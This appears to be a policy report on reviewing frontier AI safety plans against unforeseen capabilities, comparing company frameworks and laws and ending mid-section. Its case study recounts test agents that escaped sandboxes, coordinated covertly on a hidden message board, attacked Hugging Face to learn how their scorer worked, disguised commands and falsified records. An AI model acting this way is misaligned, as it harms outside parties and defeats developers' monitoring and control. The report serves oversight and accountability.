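# Reviewing safety plans for AI capabilities that did not exist when they were written

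## What the plans are and how a capability can fall outside one

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of ability. Many of them publish a document explaining how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. In this report, *safety plan*, or simply *plan*, means any such document, whether the developer calls it a framework, a policy or a protocol. A *reviewer* is whoever judges a plan, whether a regulator, an independent auditor, an outside evaluator or the developer's own oversight body.

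METR, a research organisation, proposed such plans in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised plans at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not anyone intended it or tested for it. A capability or behaviour that could lead to severe harm is a *hazard*, and *risk* is the likelihood and severity of that harm. Safety plans are hard to review because a developer applies its plan to models it trains later, and those models may do things the developer did not have in mind when writing the plan.

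### The parts of a plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has the usual parts of a safety plan. It begins with a *hazard list*, meaning the hazards that a plan or a law names one by one. This list has four entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

A plan also describes *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI arranges them in tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a model in the lowest tier offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. A model reaches the middle tier when its help to people with a basic technical background "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The help must let them do more than they could have done with all the tools available in 2021. A model in the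 top tier could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat with no human involved.

Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, help determine which tier a model has reached. Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous ability, and it decides in advance which score levels are significant. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour), expert opinion and outside evaluations before making an overall judgement. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on ability because better tools and techniques may bring out more later. It also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that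 out.

Safeguards depend on the result and include monitoring how people use a released model and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy, with encryption and access controls. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. When the company accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This document is close to what safety engineers call a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions.

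The final part sets rules for updates. OpenAI assesses the whole plan at least every twelve months and publishes material changes within 30 days. It also reports on individual models, and for the most capable ones it decides every six months whether the report needs revision.

Not all of the other companies' plans follow this whole outline. All twelve plans in METR's count included safeguards for released models and a rule for updating the plan, but only nine had capability thresholds, and only eight stated conditions for halting development. Several companies have revised their plans since.

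Thresholds and safeguards form what the industry calls an "if-then" structure. If a model shows a certain ability, the developer must assess it more closely and protect it more strongly, and a second threshold determines whether the developer may release the model with those protections. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the large developers' own industry body, recommends this structure for risks that have not yet materialised, because it keeps developers from building safeguards too soon or too late. This argument is reasonable for risks for which the plan contains a condition. But a model can also gain an ability that no condition covers, and the plan then requires no closer assessment or stronger protection.

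### Which laws require a plan

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the largest models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice turns that duty into a written plan (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the Code notify the EU's AI Office of their plan, and the Office assesses their compliance.

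California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety plan. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), they send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the law.

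New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the plans required by the law as identical to California's, but the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. An office within the Department of Financial Services implements the law, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that does not follow its own plan.

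Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirements to have a plan and to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party both start on 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's emergency management agency administers the Illinois law, and the Attorney General enforces it.

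Under all four regimes, the developer writes the plan and sets its own thresholds. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit is limited to compliance with the section that requires the plan, including whether the developer follows it. A developer could therefore follow its plan and pass without the auditor examining a hazard that the plan omits.

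### Four ways to fall outside

The classification below sorts cases by what someone would have to change for the plan to work. It is original to this report, and no statute or company plan sorts the cases this way.

A listed hazard can arrive earlier than expected. Suppose a developer plans to have its strongest cyber safeguards ready next spring, but a model finishes training this autumn with abilities already over the threshold. The developer listed the right hazard and may have set the right threshold, but it misjudged the timing, so adding hazards to the list would not help. It needs to test more often, leave a margin below the threshold and build safeguards before it trains the model that will need them. Signatories of the EU Code commit to one such precaution in a measure that METR reproduces. For each risk they identify, they define at least one tier that the model has not reached.

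In other cases, the plan lists the hazard but does not cover the setting where it occurs. For example, an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) breaks out of an internal test and attacks another firm's servers, while the plan's cyber safeguards apply only to released products. This gap is easy to miss because the relevant page of the plan looks complete. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) still describes an older plan, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach. In the version that METR surveyed, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development. At "High", one level down, security controls apply during development, but the other safeguards need only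 be ready before deployment.

The state laws require plans to address internal use, but they tie the public report on each model to deployment. Their definition of deployment excludes internal use and access that a developer gives an outsider mainly for evaluation. Developers can close this kind of gap by extending the plan's scope to every place where the model runs, including training and testing, but not by running tests earlier or making lists longer.

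An *unlisted hazard* is one that somebody has described but that the plan does not name. According to METR's comparison, in December 2025 Google DeepMind's plan covered harmful manipulation, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta's plan therefore had no threshold for an exceptionally persuasive model. A reviewer can find such a gap by reading other companies' plans, research papers and incident reports, and the developer can close it by adding the hazard or by giving a reason for leaving it out. Some omissions will be justified. The Frontier Model Forum argues for limiting plans to a narrow set of extreme risks, and a list of every hazard that anyone has feared would not help a developer decide what to test first.

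An *undescribed hazard* is one that nobody had described when the developer wrote the plan. Any example is artificial, because giving one describes the hazard. One would be a model that causes severe harm by a route found in no paper, plan or incident report. No one could have found this hazard by reading or built a test for it. A *hazard-independent safeguard* can still help. This is a protection, such as monitoring or the ability to stop a model, that should work without anyone knowing the hazard in advance. Rules for responding to surprises can also help.

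These categories can overlap, since one event can be both early and internal. Broad headings cause more trouble, because "loss of control" covers so many behaviours that a developer could claim afterwards that almost any misconduct by a model was on its list. The reviewer therefore has to check what the plan specifies for each listed hazard. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation but has published no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release suits this hazard better than testing before it. That may be correct, but it means that for manipulation, unlike cyber offence, the plan has no published level of ability at which anything must change.

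### Three approaches and five questions

Lawmakers and developers have three main ways of dealing with these gaps, and most actual regimes mix them.

The hazard list is the oldest approach. The three state laws build it into their central definition: the "catastrophic risk" that a plan must manage is a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage through one of three kinds of model conduct. With a list, a developer can prepare tests and safeguards in advance, and a reviewer can check that they exist. The approach works well when a listed hazard arrives early, provided the thresholds are sound. It gives no protection against hazards that aren't on the list, and the word "foreseeable" makes it doubtful that the laws' definition would cover them.

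An *open-ended identification duty* obliges the developer to search for severe risks beyond those on the list. Under the EU Code, signatories always assess four specified risks and, as CSET explains, must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A good search may find a few hazards that nobody had described. But an empty result is hard to interpret, because a developer that searched thoroughly and one that hardly looked can both report that they found nothing.

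A *process commitment* is a promise to take certain steps, such as reassessing or pausing, whatever the hazard turns out to be. It is the only one of the three that does not depend on somebody identifying the hazard first, so it is the main hope against hazards the plan does not describe. Much depends on two details. The *trigger* is the event, date or measurement that obliges the developer to reassess a model or the plan. The *default action* is what the plan requires while it is still unknown whether something new is dangerous. A date triggers OpenAI's yearly assessment, while its rule on model reports under EU law applies when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. That rule includes no default action during the reassessment. Without one, a process commitment can leave a dangerous model running while its developer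 studies it, though a developer that paused at every surprise would get little done.

None of the three helps in a setting the plan does not cover, so a reviewer has to ask about scope throughout. The review can follow five questions.

1. What is on the list, and how does a hazard get there? A reviewer can check this against documents that already exist, and the answer shows how much the remaining questions have to carry.
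2. How does the developer search beyond it? The reviewer needs to know who looks, where and how often, and what would count as a serious search that found nothing.
3. What must happen when something new appears? This covers the triggers and default actions, and whether they apply during training and internal use as well as after release.
4. What evidence replaces a missing test? Nobody has an agreed evaluation for a capability that has only just come to light, yet the developer still has to decide whether to go on using the model.
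5. Who decides, and who must prove what? When the evidence is thin, the outcome may depend on whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or the regulator has to show that it is not.

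## How well plans and forecasts have anticipated new capabilities

Reviewers can decide where to look first in a plan if they know which kind of surprise is most common. The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a safety plan in force at the time. The company and outside investigators later published long accounts, so reviewers can compare what the plan covered with what the agents did. Forecasts are a second kind of evidence. Researchers have asked experts when models would reach certain abilities, then recorded when the models did.

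### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they need before release. One such test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a package service that was connected to the internet. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

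On 12 May, during training and two months before the attack, an agent that could not find a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by 26 May some had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the activity at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run and advised against it.

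A week later the service crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling this response did not know about the message board, although OpenAI staff had already come across it twice.

Agents built a new board the next day. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched and meant to keep apart. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and used login credentials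 that people had left exposed online. They ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. Some agents that found the board declined to join in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company made the connection on 20 July.

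OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR found that they already had a method for working out any flag. Their chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem) showed that they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

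METR's numbers are the best available, but they have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says its report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR did not examine the events in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the history of missed warnings rests largely on OpenAI's account, which is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to the company.

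### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI already had automated monitors that could have raised the alarm. It used them to read the chains of thought of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

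OpenAI gave different explanations in writing. In its July disclosure, it said it had switched off the safeguards used in its released products because the test was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, which it considered its riskiest work.

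These explanations are compatible, since a company that expects little from a model has less reason to monitor its tests, but they suggest different remedies. If the main error was underestimating the model, better forecasts might have prevented the attack. If it was leaving evaluations out of the monitoring, monitoring every setting would have helped even with a poor forecast. The second explanation seems to me more useful for a reviewer, who can check which settings a monitor covers but not whether a developer has underestimated its next model.

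OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring techniques by then using what it learned from the investigation. The estimate also assumes that somebody would have acted on the alert, even though in June somebody received an alert and let the run continue.

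### What the plan had covered

OpenAI's hazard list included cyber capability, and in December 2025, seven months before the attack, the company warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The warning was mostly about people misusing the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* discusses how attackers might do this and how the industry could identify it. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May also lists loss of control, so both categories that the attack might fall under were on a published list before it happened.

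The gap was in where the safeguards applied. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High for cyber capability, and most safeguards at that level are required only at deployment. OpenAI never meant to deploy the research model that led the attack, so those safeguards would never have been required for it. Any rule tied to release has this serious weakness, because it does not cover models that are never released, including experimental ones, whose behaviour the developer may understand least.

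The Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no such gap, so several critics asked whether the research model had reached it. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, writes that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

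Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed on a plain reading but said this could be disputed, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it is unclear whether the ones the agents exploited were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. In August it said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI says was not involved in the attack. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* called Astra the first model OpenAI was designating at that level, so the research model had evidently not received the designation.

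The critics in Nolan's article do not raise another difficulty. The definition describes what "a model" can do, but METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Evaluators who tested one agent at a time could have rated the model below Critical, and that rating would have been correct for each agent. I don't think the published wording settles whether the work of 700 copies counts as the ability of one model. If it does count, OpenAI's safeguards came too late for a hazard it had already listed, and they were also missing from the setting where they were needed.

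### The dispute over long-range autonomy

The Preparedness Framework also provides for safeguards against misalignment, here meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. They apply when a company makes large-scale internal use of a sufficiently capable model. Before the attack, there was already a dispute over whether OpenAI was required to have these safeguards.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High capability in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to put in place the misalignment safeguards its safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

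OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable, because a model that can hack but loses track of its work after an hour has less opportunity to do damage unnoticed. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether the model has shown autonomy. If the developer has not looked hard for autonomy, or has no good test for it, the condition remains unmet and the safeguards stay off.

The argument returned in July, when Johnson told Nolan that his group had warned OpenAI in February and that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". In the ordinary sense of the words, this is hard to deny, because the agents had kept going for days. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not internal deployment, though this one involved tens of thousands of agents. It could also argue that the persistence was partly a property of the agents as a group. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, notes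 in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents' joint projects outlasted individual agents, whose successors carried on the work.

I find the critics' case stronger for July than for February. In February the outcome depended on whether one model could work alone for long periods, and no publicly reported measurement would settle that. By 5 July OpenAI had evidence from its own network. Agents had broken into the package service on 26 June and kept administrator control for over a week. Even on OpenAI's reading, that should have prompted someone to ask whether the autonomy condition now applied, and testing restarted two days later.

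Doubts about this part of the plan arose even earlier, before its weakness mattered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on what was then the new version, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use. But it called the proposed safeguards inadequate and criticized the lack of detail about how much assurance they had to provide.

### OpenAI's decision to rewrite the framework

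In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security measures would work together across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the existing framework dates from 2023.

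The company gave two reasons, the attack and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Both involved hazards already on the list, but they reflect different failures. The attack happened in a setting that the plan had largely left out. Astra's abilities were the kind the Critical threshold described, but they arrived before much of OpenAI's research infrastructure could meet the standard, and the company paused some work while it brought that infrastructure up to date.

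The rewrite was awkwardly timed because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The company was still using the old scale on 5 November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),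 published on 18 November, describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and release. OpenAI's practice has thus moved ahead of its plan, which is better than the reverse but leaves reviewers with an outdated document to hold the company to.

### What forecasters expected

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed the company to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". Its short-range forecast on cyber was good. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that the High level of cyber capability was near, and a model reached it the following February. This was an easy forecast by the standards of the field, because the company could see its next models in training and was looking only a few months ahead.

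Outside experts' forecasts have been less accurate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. One question was when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting in the virology laboratory. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which developed the test, then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

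An error of five years or more would have been a serious failure in a plan that relied on those dates. However, the test consists of written questions, and a model that answers them well may be less help to someone working in a lab. The experts were wrong about when models would reach this level, but they had described the hazard and estimated its effect. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people rose from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent on the assumption that models could match the virologists.

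The same institute found a similar error in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, it asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's follow-up study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports that the tournament's AI experts had given this outcome an 8.6 percent chance, and its practised forecasters a 2.3 percent chance.

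Other forecasts have greatly overestimated what AI could do. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2025 METR published a more careful test, a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 percent, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent. The developers took 19 percent longer with the tools.

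That trial used tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. It is still a useful warning, because the developers and experts overestimated what AI would do in practice at about the time when the virology experts were underestimating what it could do on a test. Forecasters have lately tended to expect gains in benchmark scores later than they came, but they can expect practical effects, including hazards, too early. It is therefore safer for a reviewer to ask what the AI developer would do if the ability arrived with the next model, and whether the answer depends on a date, than to simply move every date in the plan earlier.

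At the end of August 2026, Cotra wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. It is too early to score this forecast, but if agents gain that ability on time, Cotra will have correctly predicted both the hazard and its timing.

### Which kind of surprise is most common

In the cases above, plans usually described the hazard but provided for it too late or in too few settings. The virology result and Astra both came earlier than planned for. In the attack on Hugging Face, the main failure was that plans did not cover the setting where it happened, and there are other cases like it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. Cyber attack was a familiar hazard by then, but containment also failed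 during these tests.

The way the agents organised themselves is the best candidate for something that earlier plans and forecasts did not describe. Cotra lists five things she was wrong about when she joined the investigation, about a week after OpenAI's first disclosure. She expected a handful of agents that had escaped separately and perhaps exchanged notes occasionally. She assumed that they wanted answer keys. She did not foresee that agents would risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or that they would work so hard to falsify their own records. She got these things wrong even though she studies such behaviour for a living and already knew that the attack had happened.

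The hazard may already have been described, even though it surprised her. AI systems have long cheated to raise their scores, and OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The company had been training agents to work together, and it thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the probing of systems and the forbidden communication had both become more frequent during the run. The company had these signs in its records before the attack, but nobody had connected them.

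Whether the attack had been described in advance depends on how detailed a description has to be. It was common knowledge that a model may cheat on a test, but probably no plan said that hundreds of separate agents may organise an attack on another company to learn how a test is scored. In practice, a reviewer needs a description detailed enough to choose a safeguard. The general one would have been enough here, because isolating and monitoring the tests better did not require anyone to predict the details.

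It is much harder to say how often each kind occurs. Forecasting surveys cannot cover undescribed hazards, because a researcher has to describe an ability before asking when it will arrive. Incident reports have a related bias, because they cover events that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and people more readily notice what they know to look for. An undescribed hazard that has not yet caused visible damage would be missing from the record. Hindsight adds to the problem, since after any event one can usually find an old paper that mentioned something similar.

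There are also few cases to judge from. Even if a reviewer had a random sample of ten surprises and none involved an undescribed hazard, the true share that did could still be one in four at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If that share were p, the chance of finding none in ten would be (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 26 percent. The real cases are fewer than ten and far from random, and several come from one company in one summer.

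California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one party's accusation, but if the details become public, there would be many more incidents to sort. Sorting them properly would require the kind of inquiry described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to establish whether a behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs had reinforced it.

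Timing and setting account for most of the known failures, and a developer can correct them without predicting anything new, so a reviewer has good reason to start there for now. But the known failures give no reason to assume that undescribed hazards are rare.

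## Checking the list of named hazards

The hazard list is the easiest part of a plan to review, because a reviewer can compare it line by line with the laws and with other developers' lists. The comparison still takes some care, because two lists can use the same heading for different hazards, and a developer may have left a hazard out on purpose.

### What the current lists contain

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by how much harm a single incident causes and what the model did to contribute. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion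 or theft if a person did it.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, used a different test. It defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from one of the same kinds of weapon, or from a model acting without supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The legislature later amended the act to use California's definition instead.

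The EU Code's four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and has apparently not yet been replaced. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

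| | State laws (California's definition) | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed number | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and the like | "Severe" harm; "significant" harm for some entries |
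| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes, two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Under research only | No threshold | Yes, with chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | Yes | No threshold | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Yes, exploratory |
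| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Under research only | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned systems | Yes, as stealth and situational awareness |
| Automated AI research | No separate entry | No separate entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, two thresholds |

Most of the lists include cyberattacks, but they cover different situations. California's wording would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face if they had done enough damage. It probably would not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step, because a human would be supervising the model's conduct. OpenAI's threshold covers that case, because a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, regardless of who directs it. A developer that copied its list from California's statute would leave out the misuse that OpenAI was mainly worried about in December 2025.

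Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles legal definitions in separate documents. A reviewer therefore cannot conclude from the policy alone that Anthropic neglects the subject. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, notes that Anthropic said at the time that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Anthropic had still not added a threshold by July 2026, and the policy's change log does not include the investigation's findings.

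The minimum level of harm each list sets matters as much as its headings. An attack that killed 300 people would be far over California's minimum and well under OpenAI's, and their monetary minimums differ by a factor of hundreds. The law can therefore require a developer to manage a hazard that is too small for the developer's own main plan. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by writing a second document for their legal duties. Google does not appear to have done the same. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes this. If a company has two documents, the reviewer needs both, and needs to know which one applies to a model when they conflict.

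The three companies all list biological and chemical weapons, and all ask how much a model adds to what people could do without it, but they measure from different starting points. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its higher threshold, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

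The companies' thresholds also concern different people. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches it if it can substitute for a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share, and the weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. Google's thresholds concern people with low to medium resources. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's without either company having made a mistake.

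### How a hazard gets onto a list

OpenAI has published the most explicit rule for deciding which capabilities go on its main list. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI calls plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI measures the listed capabilities, or Tracked Categories, for every release that the framework covers and prepares safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

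Biological weapons show how the criteria work. The risk is plausible because one can describe how the capability would lead to harm, with a model guiding a person with little training through the steps of making a known pathogen. It is measurable because OpenAI can test a model on each of those steps. Its evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the pathogen, and include laboratory troubleshooting. The risk is severe because thousands could die. It is net new if the person could not have done it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. It is irremediable because nobody can take back a pathogen once it has spread.

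The fixed date in the "net new" criterion is a good idea. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every model would look only slightly more capable than the last, and a large increase in danger could build up over several models.

"Measurable" causes more difficulty, because a hazard's place on the list then depends on whether it can be tested for as well as on how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved them off its main list in April 2025, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, so nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The harm would clearly be severe, but OpenAI does not say which criterion the capability fails. It also mentions physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which bear on whether the risk is plausible. Still, a company that cannot study a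 process has no good way to build a test for it, so measurement was probably a large part of the reason.

Requiring a test before a hazard can join the main list is a bigger problem for new capabilities, because the least understood hazards will tend to be added last. Suppose testers notice a model's copies organising themselves in large groups, as the agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Someone can easily describe how this might lead to severe harm, but if every existing evaluation tests one agent at a time, the capability stays off the main list until somebody builds a test for groups.

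There is still a serious argument for the criterion, because engineers cannot apply a threshold that nobody can measure, and a reviewer cannot check it. Anthropic took the opposite course and has had to redefine its thresholds repeatedly as a result. It lists automated research, and a model reaches that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

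Anthropic (2026) admits that its doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 9. Doubling that progress means fitting two such years into one, which is a factor of 81. In April, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It revised the threshold again in July. A model that dramatically sped up research would not meet the doubling condition if other causes slowed research enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

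Anthropic's approach seems better for a hazard this large. The company has to keep explaining in public what the entry means, whereas a hazard left off the list because there is no test for it can be forgotten. But each time the company redefines the entry, it could also make a threshold easier to stay under, so a reviewer should compare the wording of the old and new versions.

The other two companies' rules for listing a hazard are looser than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind chooses areas where early research suggests significant or severe risks are most likely to arise, drawing on internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside work. It then identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. It publishes no criteria that would let an outsider predict whether a given hazard will qualify. Anthropic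 promises to document its criteria in its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, so a reviewer has to look for them there and check whether they change between reports.

### OpenAI's waiting list

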